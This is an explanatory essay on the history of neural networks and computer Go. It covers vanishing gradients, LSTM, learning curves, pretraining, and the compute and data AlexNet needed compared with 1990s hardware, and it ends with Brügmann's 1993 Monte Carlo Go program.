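Most networks of the time used the logistic sigmoid or another S-shaped function. The logistic sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has the slope f(z) × (1 − f(z)), which is largest at z = 0, where it equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each factor is therefore below 1 unless the weight is larger than 4, and a product of many such numbers shrinks exponentially. The table gives the largest share of the signal that can remain.

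| Weight on each connection | Largest factor per layer | Left after 5 layers | Left after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are best cases, because a unit whose output is 0.9 has a slope of only 0.09. With weights of 1, ten layers of such units shrink the error signal to about 3 parts in 100 billion. The layers near the output learn while those near the input hardly change.

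Taking larger steps or using larger weights doesn't solve the problem. Larger steps increase all the weight changes by the same proportion, so the lower layers remain just as far behind. Larger weights push the units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is close to zero. With a weight of 8 and an incoming signal of 1, z is 8 and the slope is about 0.00034, so the factor (weight times slope) is about 0.003.

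In a real network the signal returns along many paths, and the contributions can add up or cancel. Hochreiter proved that in a network of n connected units the signal still dies away exponentially if every weight is smaller than 4/n. His supervisor, Schmidhuber, points out that under other conditions the signal can grow out of bounds, which also ruins learning.

The problem is worst in recurrent networks, because each time step acts as another layer. Hochreiter compared training methods on a task in which the network had to reproduce the first symbol of a sequence at the end. With a delay of four steps, a standard gradient method succeeded in at most 78 percent of trials, after about a million training sequences. With ten steps, it never succeeded within five million. *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) also showed why training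 gets harder as the network has to retain information for longer.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed a recurrent network called long short-term memory (LSTM) to avoid the problem. It has special units that let the error signal flow back undiminished, and other units that act as gates to protect what the special units have stored. On the same task, LSTM bridged 100 steps in every trial after training on about 5,000 sequences. In a harder version, it bridged 1,000 steps after 49,000 sequences.

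A new design raised the success rate on the same task from zero to 100 percent, which is strong evidence that ideas were the main limit on recurrent networks with long delays. But this does not explain the whole stall, because interest in neural networks stayed low for another decade after Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published LSTM in 1997. Schmidhuber dates the first successful use of LSTM on speech to 2004, and says that compute had to become 1,000 times cheaper before Google could base its translation service on it in 2016. The argument is also weak for networks with two hidden layers. With weights of 2, the signal can reach the bottom of such a network with a quarter of its strength, which slows learning but does not stop it.

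### Would small successes grow?

Critics doubted that results on small problems meant anything for large ones. In 1969 the mathematician Seymour Papert and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote *Perceptrons*, which many people blamed for ending an earlier wave of network research. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert examined one of the new movement's showpieces, a network that learned to tell whether two binary inputs differ. Supporters saw this as an important step because a network without hidden layers cannot do it. The training took 2,232 presentations, or 558 for each of the four possible inputs. Papert asked what property of the task made learning so slow, and which tasks would be slower still. He called the story of powerful new network mechanisms "seriously exaggerated".

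Minsky and Papert reissued their book the same year with a new prologue and epilogue. According to Liu's *Reading Perceptrons* (2023), they felt that people had missed the book's lesson and that history was repeating itself. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to Minsky the conjecture that "no such procedures will work very well on large-scale nets", except for problems of "low order".

In Liu's account of the mathematics, the order of a problem is the number of inputs that at least one unit in the middle layer must receive at once. To decide whether an image contains an odd number of lit pixels, some unit must receive input from every pixel, so the order equals the number of pixels. To decide whether a figure is one connected piece, the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of pixels. These proofs cover simple networks whose middle layer does not learn, and they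 do not establish that larger trained networks will fail. The conjecture about scale was a forecast, and the exception made it hard to refute because nobody knew the order of a task such as recognising a dog.

Papert saw that early results are hard to judge. He recalled critics who had complained that the Wright brothers' short hop on a beach did not show that air transport was feasible. They were right that the flight was not enough evidence, but air transport later proved feasible.

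Supporters of neural networks lacked a theory that could settle whether a network would perform well on new examples, which is called generalisation. Hinton wrote in 1989 that much of the research had no formal definition of correct generalisation. Experimenters judged that a network generalised well if they agreed with its answers. In one of his own experiments, a network learned 100 of 104 facts about two family trees and then got the other four right. Nobody could predict from this result when a network would fail. The usual fear was overfitting, in which a network with many weights and few examples memorises the examples. Existing theory predicted good results only if the training data held far more information than it takes to specify the weights.

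Support vector machines came with a theory, largely the work of Vladimir Vapnik at Bell Labs, that linked the expected error on new examples to the width of the margin between classes. Under this theory, a machine with many parameters could still be safe from overfitting. This gave the method a clear advantage for researchers who cared about guarantees, even where its measured error was no better than a neural network's.

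### Predicting the value of more data

Bell Labs researchers found a way to test whether results on small training sets would improve with more data. Training one network on their full collection of 60,000 digits took three weeks, and they wanted to know beforehand whether it would be worth it. *Learning Curves* (1993), by Cortes, Larry Jackel, Vapnik and colleagues, describes how errors change as the training set grows. Jackel, who led the group, and Vapnik later bet against each other on the future of neural networks.

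A network's error on its training examples is lower than its error on new ones. As the number of examples l grows, the first rises, the second falls, and both approach a common value a. Cortes and colleagues described this with two formulas:

test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

The average of the two errors is a, and half their difference is b/l^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. A few short training runs are enough to draw the line and extend it.

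Suppose a network has a test error of 3 percent and a training error of 1 percent after training on 10,000 images, and errors of 2.5 and 1.5 percent after training on 20,000. The two errors average 2 percent both times, so a is 2 percent. Half the difference between them falls from 1 to 0.5 percentage points when the data double, so α is 1. With 60,000 images, the test error should be about 2.2 percent. More data will never bring this network's test error below 2 percent, so further progress would need a different or larger network.

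Cortes and colleagues compared LeCun's existing digit network with a version that had more feature maps, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern across the image. From training runs on up to 12,000 digits, they predicted that the larger network would make less than half as many errors as the old one when trained on all 60,000. The full training took three weeks, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

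A small dataset can make the wrong method look best. Cortes and colleagues illustrated this with three imaginary classifiers, where the best one at 10,000 examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000. Anyone who compared networks with simpler methods on a few thousand examples risked choosing the wrong one. Cortes and colleagues also found that α, the exponent for how fast the avoidable part of the error falls with more data, was smaller on harder tasks. Reducing that error tenfold takes ten times the data if α is 1, but 100 times if α is ½. Their tasks were all small by later standards, so the results don't establish how much data photographs would need, but the trend suggests that the data shortage was worse for hard problems than for digits.

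Compute limited how often anyone could run such a test. Each run took three weeks, so one machine could train about 17 full-sized networks a year. At LeCun's 10 million FLOP per second, each run used roughly 2 × 10¹³ FLOP.

### Hinton's four reasons

In his slides, which date from the mid-2010s, Hinton looked back at backpropagation in 1986 and wrote: "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed." He gave four reasons of his own:

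1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers set the starting weights "in a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong output function for the units.

The estimated gap in computing speed is about right. LeCun says the sigmoid units that backpropagation needs became practical only in the late 1980s, when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations per second. The graphics cards of the early 2010s managed around a trillion FLOP per second, hundreds of thousands of times faster. The size of the data gap depends on the task. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images are about 165 times the 7,291 digits of 1989 and 20 times the Bell Labs collection, so "thousands" fits photographs better than handwriting, for which large collections already existed.

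Cortes and colleagues' curves are better evidence than the size of either gap. They show that the larger digit network kept improving with more data. Karpathy found a similar gain when he reran the 1989 network, but it required machine time that the network's builders could hardly have obtained.

The third and fourth reasons are milder forms of the vanishing gradient problem. Each layer multiplies the error signal by a weight and a slope, and Hinton says that researchers had chosen both badly. He prefers the rectified linear unit, y = max(0, x), which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, four times the sigmoid's maximum slope, so weights of ordinary size can carry the signal down through many layers. Schmidhuber dates rectified linear units to 1969, so this partial fix had been in print for 20 years before the stall.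 It also needs less calculation than the sigmoid.

Hinton's list leaves out local minima and the lack of theory, which were popular explanations at the time. But an earlier slide in the same lecture still includes poor local optima among the faults of backpropagation in deep networks, so his view seems to have changed in stages.

### The pretraining detour

Interest in neural networks returned because of an explanation that turned out to be partly wrong. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues trained deep networks by a new route. They believed that backpropagation failed when it started from random weights, so they first gave each layer useful weights by a method that needs no labels. This is unsupervised pretraining, and it works on one layer at a time:

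1. The program shows the layer a training image. Each hidden unit switches on with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs.
2. It runs the layer backwards and produces a reconstruction of the image from the hidden units.
3. It updates the hidden units again, this time from the reconstruction.
4. It changes the weight between input i and hidden unit j by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩⁰ − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩¹). The first term measures how often the two are on together for the real image, the second how often for the reconstruction, and ε is a small step size.

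After training on many images, the program freezes the layer and uses its outputs to train the next one. Once every layer is trained, ordinary backpropagation with labels adjusts all the layers together. In 2009 Hinton's group used this method to recognise the basic sounds of speech with an error rate of 23.0 percent. The best earlier result was 24.4 percent, which required averaging several models.

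Schmidhuber had used an idea similar to the 2006 method for recurrent networks in 1991. He describes the 2006 method as a version for a more limited kind of network, though he is defending his own claim to priority. The later version was the one that changed opinion. LeCun writes that by 2007 its results had interested enough researchers to revive the subject, which he, Hinton and Bengio had spent several years trying to do through workshops and summer schools.

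Hinton's slides give two explanations of why pretraining helps. The first is that it makes optimisation easier by putting the weights in a good region, so backpropagation needs to change them only a little. The second is that it reduces overfitting. Labels contain too little information to set millions of weights, about 3.3 bits for one of ten digits, whereas pretraining learns from the images, which contain far more. If optimisation was the obstacle, deep networks should have kept failing from random starts even on fast machines, whereas if it was overfitting, the benefit of pretraining should shrink as labelled data grew.

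Three results soon tested them. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, examined the starting weights. A common rule at the time drew each weight at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. Such weights have a variance of 1/(3n), so when units are near the middle of their range, the variance of the signal falls to a third of its previous value at each layer, and to 1/243 of its original value after five. Glorot and Bengio instead drew the weights with a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the layers on either side. This keeps the signals at roughly the same strength in both directions. They found that it closed much of the gap between networks trained from random weights and pretrained ones, and that the logistic sigmoid was a particularly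 bad choice for deep networks. Because the change needed no extra compute or data, their result supports Hinton's third and fourth reasons, and thus an explanation based on ideas.

The digit network that Cireşan and colleagues trained in the same year supports the compute explanation. It had five hidden layers, no pretraining, an S-shaped output function and simple random starting weights. It beat the record using plain backpropagation on a graphics card, with a constant supply of distorted images, although by the optimisation account it should have failed. Poor starting conditions had apparently made deep training slow, and faster hardware could make up for that. The result is weaker evidence about data, since digits are easy to distort without changing their meaning, while photographs of animals and objects vary in many more ways.

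AlexNet brought the changes together in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a convolutional network with seven hidden layers on graphics cards, using 1.2 million labelled photographs, rectified linear units and dropout. These were the errors in the ImageNet contest, again counting each system's five best guesses:

| Team | Error |
|---|---|
| University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
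| University of Tokyo | 26.1% |
| University of Oxford | 26.9% |
| INRIA and Xerox | 27.0% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.5% |

A version of AlexNet that also learned from additional images reached 15.3 percent error, the source of the usually quoted 85 percent accuracy. The next four teams finished within 3.4 points of one another. Hinton describes the vision systems of the day as complicated chains of hand-built stages, whose builders typically tuned the early stages by adjusting a few parameters. AlexNet differed from its rivals in method, compute and software, and from the networks of the 1990s in data as well, so its result cannot show which change mattered most. The result fits best with a shortage of several complementary inputs.

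AlexNet clearly answered two of the old doubts. A network trained by backpropagation worked very well at large scale, on a task that no one had designed to suit it. It also recognised new photographs well despite having about 60 million weights, some 50 for every training image, once dropout was used to reduce memorisation.

Hinton later concluded that optimisation does not need pretraining, but that pretraining still helps a network generalise when it has few labelled examples for its number of weights. He also argued that anyone with enough computing power should always use far more weights than labels, which is nearly the reverse of the older advice to keep networks small. The overfitting explanation therefore survived. Schmidhuber notes that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, rely heavily on pretraining. They do so because unlabelled text is plentiful.

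### Tools that few people had

LeCun and Hinton both attribute the loss of interest partly to slow computers and the cost of collecting large labelled datasets. LeCun also gives two engineering causes. Building a flexible program for simulating networks took a great deal of effort, and many research institutions were reluctant to distribute their code.

In 1987 LeCun and Léon Bottou began writing a neural network simulator called SN. They controlled it through their own dialect of Lisp, at a time when convenient languages for numerical work, such as Matlab and Python, were not yet common. SN eventually let users assemble networks from standard modules and computed the derivatives for backpropagation automatically, as modern tools do. Other groups had to write their own version or do without. LeCun and Bottou could not release SN as open-source software until 2002, when they were leaving AT&T,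 and by then few people wanted it. In his 2017 foreword to the reissue of the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Bottou wrote that neural network research had "died again" before it returned two decades later as deep learning.

The lack of shared tools helps to explain why the Bell Labs group's skills did not spread. A researcher who built a deep network from a published description, without the many small tricks that made it work, would often get a poor result and blame the method. This lack of tools also explains how convolutional networks could read a large share of the country's cheques while most academics thought neural networks had failed.

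Free software did not revive neural network research in 2002, when ordinary computers were still slow and large labelled datasets were scarce. Several groups, including teams at Microsoft and Stanford, had run convolutional networks on graphics cards before Krizhevsky did. LeCun says computer vision researchers largely ignored record results from such networks on other tasks. Krizhevsky's team in Toronto published its code as well as its result, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

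## Could deep learning have been trained earlier?

The published details of AlexNet's training are enough to calculate how long older computers would have needed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is plausible for the hardware. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At top speed, the pair would have done about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies that they averaged about 30 percent of their top speed, or 10¹² FLOP per second.

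### AlexNet on the computers of 1997

A 1997 workstation ran at about 10⁸ FLOP per second, so training AlexNet on one would have taken 4.7 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 150 years.

The fastest computer of that year was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. According to Sandia's press release *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*, it had 9,072 Pentium Pro processors and a top speed of 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP per second, though Sandia's scientists had reached 1.28 × 10¹² in practice. At 10¹² FLOP per second, it would have trained AlexNet in about five and a half days, as fast as Krizhevsky's two cards. But few programs keep thousands of processors busy, and at a tenth of that speed training would have taken 54 days.

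A neural network researcher had no ordinary way to get two months on a machine like ASCI Red. The US Department of Energy bought it for $55 million to simulate ageing nuclear weapons without test explosions, and its users were scientists at the country's three weapons laboratories. Eight of its 84 cabinets only served to separate secret work from the rest.

A single training run would have cost much less than the whole computer. ASCI Red was still among the world's 500 fastest computers nine years after Sandia switched it on, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. Its price spread over those nine years comes to about $17,000 a day. At that rate, training AlexNet would have cost about $90,000 at full speed or $900,000 at a tenth of full speed, before electricity and staff. DARPA's study of the late 1980s had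 recommended spending $50 million a year on neural networks, so this would have been a plausible sum for a government programme.

Three years later, a university could build a machine that was, in theory, fast enough to train AlexNet. Around 2000, Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards connected 98 ordinary PCs at the Australian National University into a cluster called Bunyip, which they describe in *92¢ /MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019). It cost $150,913, including three weeks of labour. Bunyip trained neural networks at 1.63 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so AlexNet's arithmetic would have taken it 33 days.

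Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, ran backpropagation on GF11, an experimental IBM computer with 566 processors. Witbrock had been training networks at Carnegie Mellon University to recognise spoken digits, and a typical run took a week. He and Zagha thought a program several orders of magnitude faster might make it worth trying to recognise general English, and IBM offered them the use of GF11.

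| Machine | Year | FLOP per second | Time to train AlexNet | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF11 | 1989 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ (top speed) | 16 months | IBM and its guests |
| Workstation | 1997 | 10⁸ | 150 years | most research groups |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 10¹² | 5.4 days, or 54 at a tenth of the speed | three weapons laboratories |
| Bunyip | 2000 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 33 days | a university with $151,000 |
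| Two GTX 580 cards | 2012 | 10¹² | 5 to 6 days | anyone with a PC and about $600 |

A machine capable of training a network of AlexNet's size existed in 1997, but it was far too expensive for a neural network group, and its owners wanted it for other work. By 2000, the price of adequate hardware had fallen to about the size of a university equipment grant. From then on, affordable hardware was on sale, but hardly anyone in the field used it on this scale.

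Bunyip's longest training run took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The first entry in Epoch AI's list of notable models since 2010, a University of Montreal network from May 2010, took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 90 times less. A 1997 workstation could have trained the Montreal network in six weeks, so slow computers can't fully explain why deep networks of that size became common only around 2010.

### Could ImageNet have existed in 1997?

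AlexNet also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs. As a doctoral student, Fei-Fei Li had built a collection called Caltech 101, with 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had checked the images herself over a few months. Her algorithms did better with larger and more varied data. When she moved to Princeton in 2007, she started from a vision scientist's estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. Understanding AI describes how she got from there to ImageNet:

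1. Li took WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and removed the verbs, the adjectives and nouns for things nobody can photograph, such as "truth". That left about 22,000 countable objects.
2. Her team used Google's image search to find candidate photographs of each object.
3. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each candidate and confirmed or rejected it, which spared Li the 18 years of student labour she had first expected.
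4. Three people checked each of the 14 million images in the final collection, which makes at least 42 million checks.

Li's laboratory spent the two years of work "on the knife-edge of our finances", while many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many images. After the first two ImageNet contests, Li began to wonder whether they were right.

Nobody could have followed these steps in 1997, before Google's image search and Mechanical Turk existed. But AlexNet needed only the contest's 1.2 million training images. If labelling time is proportional to the number of images, Li's students would have labelled these in about a year and a half, so a well-funded group could have done it without an online marketplace.

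Collecting the photographs would have been harder. The contest needed about 1,200 pictures for each of its 1,000 categories, and in 1997 most photographs were on paper. A worker scanning one a minute would have needed 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to scan them all. Finding 1,200 different pictures of each kind of object might well have taken longer.

Smaller projects of this kind did go ahead. Aberdeen and his colleagues bought 168,000 labelled images of printed Japanese characters, which a research group in Buffalo had scanned from books, faxes, newspapers and magazines. A set of 1.2 million images, about seven times larger, could have been built for the cost of a large research project. But someone would have had to fund it, and ten years later Li still met a lot of doubt about a cheaper version.

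Once Aberdeen and colleagues had the compute, with Bunyip, they ran short of data. Their network had 1.73 million weights, ten for every labelled image, so they made millions of extra training images by blurring, shifting and thickening the originals. As they increased the training set from about 344,000 images to 1.8 million, the test error fell from 51 to 33 percent, then stopped falling. The network's error rate was only 5 percent on the most common characters, but it had memorised the rare ones, some of which had just one or two original images. The researchers concluded that more original images would be better than more distorted copies.

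The network trained on Bunyip had a single hidden layer and did not share weights across the image. A convolutional network would probably have needed fewer examples, and LeCun's group had published that design more than ten years earlier. So Bunyip is not clear evidence that a shortage of data was the obstacle.

### What could 2012 hardware have trained?

AlexNet used two graphics cards because that is what the Toronto group had. Epoch AI estimated that someone with unlimited money could have trained a network with about 10²⁶ FLOP in three months on cards of the same model. That is 200 million times AlexNet's compute. Epoch AI compares this with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, though GPT-4 used only a fifth as much according to Epoch AI's own list.

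The run would have needed more than 16 million cards, which would have cost about $5 billion at around $300 each. The hard part is keeping so many cards busy when they must constantly exchange results, so Epoch AI's simulation divides the work in three ways at once. It trains 1,024 copies of the network on different examples, splits each copy into 32 consecutive groups of layers, and spreads each group's arithmetic over 512 cards, for a total of 16.8 million.

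Some of the inputs are guesses, including the communication delay between cards, and the $5 billion leaves out the surrounding computers, the network and the electricity. A GTX 580 drew up to 244 watts, so 16 million of them could have drawn about four gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Still, the estimate suggests that physics and chip technology did not rule out such a run in 2012. They did rule it out in 1997, when ASCI Red would have needed three million years.

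MIT FutureTech asked a similar question about cost in May 2026. Its estimates for training a current frontier model, again about 10²⁶ FLOP, are in today's money:

| Year | Machine | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | price spread over 9 years, always at full speed | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan | price spread over 7 years, 25% of full speed | $12 billion |
| 2026 | rented Nvidia H100 chips | $1.50 an hour per chip, 40% of full speed | $105 million |

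The accompanying text overstates the fall in cost between 1946 and 2012 by a factor of a thousand. It gives the fall as 719 trillion-fold, but the dollar figures imply about 700 billion-fold. The same error affects the claim that efficiency improved 6 trillion times more before 2012 than after it, which should be about 6 billion.

The corrected comparison can still mislead, because it compares a 66-year period with a 14-year one. By MIT FutureTech's own figures, the cost halved about every 20 months before 2012 and about every 25 months since, so hardware got cheaper at a similar pace in both periods.

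The figure for 2012 also depends on the choice of machine. Titan's speed is given for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. Neural networks work with less precision, and Aberdeen's group had already found 32 bits sufficient. The GTX 580 was eight times faster at 32 bits than at 64. If we cost Epoch AI's 16 million cards by the method used for Titan, a share of their purchase price plus electricity comes to roughly $1 billion in today's money. That leaves out the rest of the equipment, but it suggests $12 billion is too high and that costs have fallen much less than 114-fold since 2012.

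### Spending after 2010

For about 40 years, until 2010, researchers relied on cheaper chips to train larger neural networks and spent about the same amount on each experiment, though they could have bought more hardware. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles estimates of training compute for 123 important systems going back to 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that computers became about 50,000 times faster in the decades after 1969 and neural networks grew in proportion, so the cost of running one stayed roughly the same.

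On that trend, a typical system of 2010 took about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with AlexNet's compute would not have appeared until around 2030. AlexNet came 18 years early because the Toronto group used graphics cards and a long training run, not because it spent more. Moving from ordinary processors to graphics cards made training about 35 times faster by 2012, according to Thompson and colleagues. Gaming cards were cheap, and Krizhevsky was willing to let one network train for most of a week.

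After 2012 people did spend more. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. From late 2015, large companies also trained a group of models that used 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest, beginning with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The researchers were not confident that these models form a separate group, and their data include only 19 systems from before 2010, but the change of pace around 2010 is too large for either problem to explain. Epoch AI's longer record, which runs to 2025, shows compute growing by a factor of four to five each year.

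Epoch AI estimates that, for the largest models since 2018, each year the chips got 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training lasted 1.53 times longer. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth in training compute. The rest came from using more chips and training for longer, both of which cost money.

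Epoch AI estimates that Google's 2016 translation system cost about $200,000 in compute to train, and that the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to its *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals include running models for customers as well as training them.

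Companies started to spend heavily on neural networks after AlexNet showed that larger networks trained on more data gave better results. In 1997 nobody had such a result to show funders, so spending was low partly because progress had stalled.

### What one training run leaves out

The figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP covers only the final run. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, reports that Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom. If the two cards ran all year, they had time for about 66 full runs. That much computation would have taken ASCI Red a year at full speed or ten years at a tenth of full speed, and it would have taken Bunyip six years.

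AlexNet's final training run followed other experiments, including a Toronto test of dropout on ImageNet from June 2012. Epoch AI lists that test at 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than half as much as AlexNet. Someone in 1997 would have had to discover dropout, and the value of rectified linear units in large networks, before a run like AlexNet's was worth attempting.

Memory is another obstacle. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 million bytes at 32 bits each. ASCI Red had nearly 600 billion bytes of memory in total, but only about 66 million per processor. The simplest way to divide training among processors is to give each one its own copy of the network and a different set of examples, as Witbrock and Zagha did on GF11. A copy of AlexNet would not have fitted in the memory of one ASCI Red processor, so a programmer would have had to split the network across several.

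Processors must also combine their results each time the weights change. AlexNet's weights changed after every 128 images, about 840,000 times in all. Bunyip took 4.9 seconds to combine the results for its own network. AlexNet was 35 times larger, so at the same rate each round would have taken almost three minutes. All 840,000 rounds would have taken four and a half years, compared with 33 days for the arithmetic.

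Changing the weights less often would save time but might slow the learning. Witbrock and Zagha gave the example of a network that learned to turn written text into speech in ten passes through its examples, with the weights changing after each example. They doubted that ten large updates, one per pass, would do as well. Krizhevsky dealt with the problem by splitting AlexNet across two cards that exchanged results only at certain layers.

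Software makes a similar difference. Much of Bunyip's speed came from its builders' own matrix multiplication program, which was up to 29 times faster than a simple version. With a standard library working in 64 bits, AlexNet would have taken 78 days instead of 33. GF11's processors could not divide, so Witbrock and Zagha had to approximate the sigmoid with a table of stored values. Krizhevsky started with much better tools. He had already used Nvidia's CUDA to write a program for convolutional networks, which he had tried on a much smaller set of images. For AlexNet he extended that program to run on two cards.

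## Why did Go programs stay weak for so long?

Judging whether older computers could have trained AlexNet takes some guesswork. The same kind of question can be answered more directly for computer Go, because a physicist published the central idea in 1993 and reported how fast his computers ran it. Other Go programmers did almost nothing with the idea for ten years.

Go is a Chinese board game more than 2,000 years old. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, though beginners often use 9 by 9. Stones never move once placed. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy and the empty points they surround. A player cannot capture a group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because they would have to fill both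 at once.

### Why the methods of chess failed

Neither of the two steps in a chess program, looking ahead and scoring positions, worked well in Go.

Looking ahead took too much computation. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, compares Go with chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from, and a Go player about 200. With the usual shortcuts, a search 14 moves deep covers some 60 billion positions in chess and about ten thousand trillion in Go. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue would need five minutes for the chess search and a year and a half for the Go search.

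The other problem was scoring positions. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces to get a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go all stones are alike, and a large group may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can eventually capture it. Bouzy and Cazenave's survey *Computer Go* (2001) called the lack of a good scoring function the biggest obstacle.

Go has a scoring rule that any beginner could program. Each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The rule is exact only once the board is almost full, however. On a 19 by 19 board, a program playing itself needs about 720 moves to get there, while people agree on the result and stop after about 250. No search could look far enough ahead to use the rule. To score a position earlier, a program had to work out which groups would survive, and that took many small searches.

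The difficulty of scoring positions held Go programs back more than the number of possible moves did. Go on a 9 by 9 board has fewer possible positions than chess (about 10⁴⁰ against 10⁵⁰) and a similar number of legal moves each turn. If size had been the main difficulty, chess methods should have worked on the small board. Yet in 2001 the best 9 by 9 programs were still far weaker than good human players. Bouzy and Cazenave rejected the explanation that nobody had tried hard enough on the small board.

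### Programs built from human knowledge

Cheap personal computers attracted many more Go programmers in the mid-1980s, and regular tournaments followed. According to Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud's *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, a typical program of the time had several thousand hand-made patterns of stones, a function that spread each stone's influence over nearby points, rules for recognising eyes, and special searches for capturing stones. It also looked ahead over the whole board, but only a few moves deep and only at moves the other parts had suggested.

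One of the strongest Go programs was The Many Faces of Go, by David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard. It recognised about 1,100 patterns and had some 200 strategic principles, such as attacking weak groups. These cut the 200 or so legal moves to between five and ten worth considering.

The Ing Cup, an annual tournament held from 1987 to 2000, is the best record of progress. Each year the winning program played three young people, often students training to be professionals, and received a handicap of extra stones on the board. Goliath won with 17 extra stones in 1991 and Handtalk with 11 in 1997. The winning handicap fell by an average of one stone a year, the rate Grace found for Go programs in general. When the tournament ended in 2000, no program had won with nine stones, the largest handicap in normal use.

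These results probably overstate the programs' strength, because someone who knew a program's weaknesses could do much better against it. In 1998 the professional Janice Kim beat Handtalk after giving it more than 20 stones. Martin Müller, who wrote Go programs, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won.

In 1997 Fotland said, "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go", and argued that a program had to play smart like a person. He was right about brute force as chess programmers used it, because extra speed is of little use to a program that can't tell good positions from bad. But he concluded that programs needed human knowledge, which proved very hard to write down.

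For his doctoral thesis in the 1990s, the French computer scientist Bruno Bouzy built one version of a Go program from what strong players said about their thinking and another from what novices said. The novice version played better. He thought this was because experts talk about high-level ideas and leave out the basic skills beneath them, so a program built from their comments lacks those skills. Bouzy spent most of the next decade adding knowledge to his program, Indigo.

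### Gobble, 1993

In 1990 Bruce Abramson proposed a different way to score a position, by playing many random games from it to the end and averaging the results. The method needs no judgement about unfinished positions, because the end of a game is easy to score. Methods that rely on random sampling like this are called Monte Carlo methods. Abramson tried his on a small version of the board game Othello.

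Bernd Brügmann, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, applied the same idea to Go. Brügmann (1993), in *Monte Carlo Go*, describes a program called Gobble, which chose a move as follows:

1. It kept a list of points on the board for each side, with the best moves so far at the top.
2. It swapped some neighbouring entries at random, often at first and less and less as it went on.
3. It played a whole game, with each side working down its list and never filling its own eyes.
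4. It counted the score and updated the average result of every move played in that game.
5. After several hundred games, it played the move at the top of its list.

Gradually reducing the random swaps is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling that lets the atoms in a metal settle into a regular crystal. Apart from the rules of Go, Gobble had only the instruction about eyes. Without it, the random games would hardly ever end.

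Brügmann played 20 games on a 9 by 9 board between Gobble, which had almost no knowledge of Go, and a version of The Many Faces of Go, the North American champion program. Gobble needed a handicap of only two or three stones to have a chance. He put its strength at about 25 kyu. Lower kyu numbers mean stronger players, and a person who has played a few games is usually between 30 and 35 kyu, so Gobble was better than a human beginner.

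Gobble wasted moves on threats that any opponent would answer, because the opponents in its random games often failed to answer them. It also played too few games. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many. After 10,000 games from an empty board, Gobble rated the best opening move at 5.3 points and the worst at 0.9, and Brügmann estimated the error at about 0.6 points. Gobble could play only about 500 games per move, which would have made the error about 2.7 points, more than half the gap between the best and worst moves.

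He suggested using faster machines, parallel computers and special chips, and adding patterns of good play to the random games. Go programmers adopted most of these suggestions more than ten years later.

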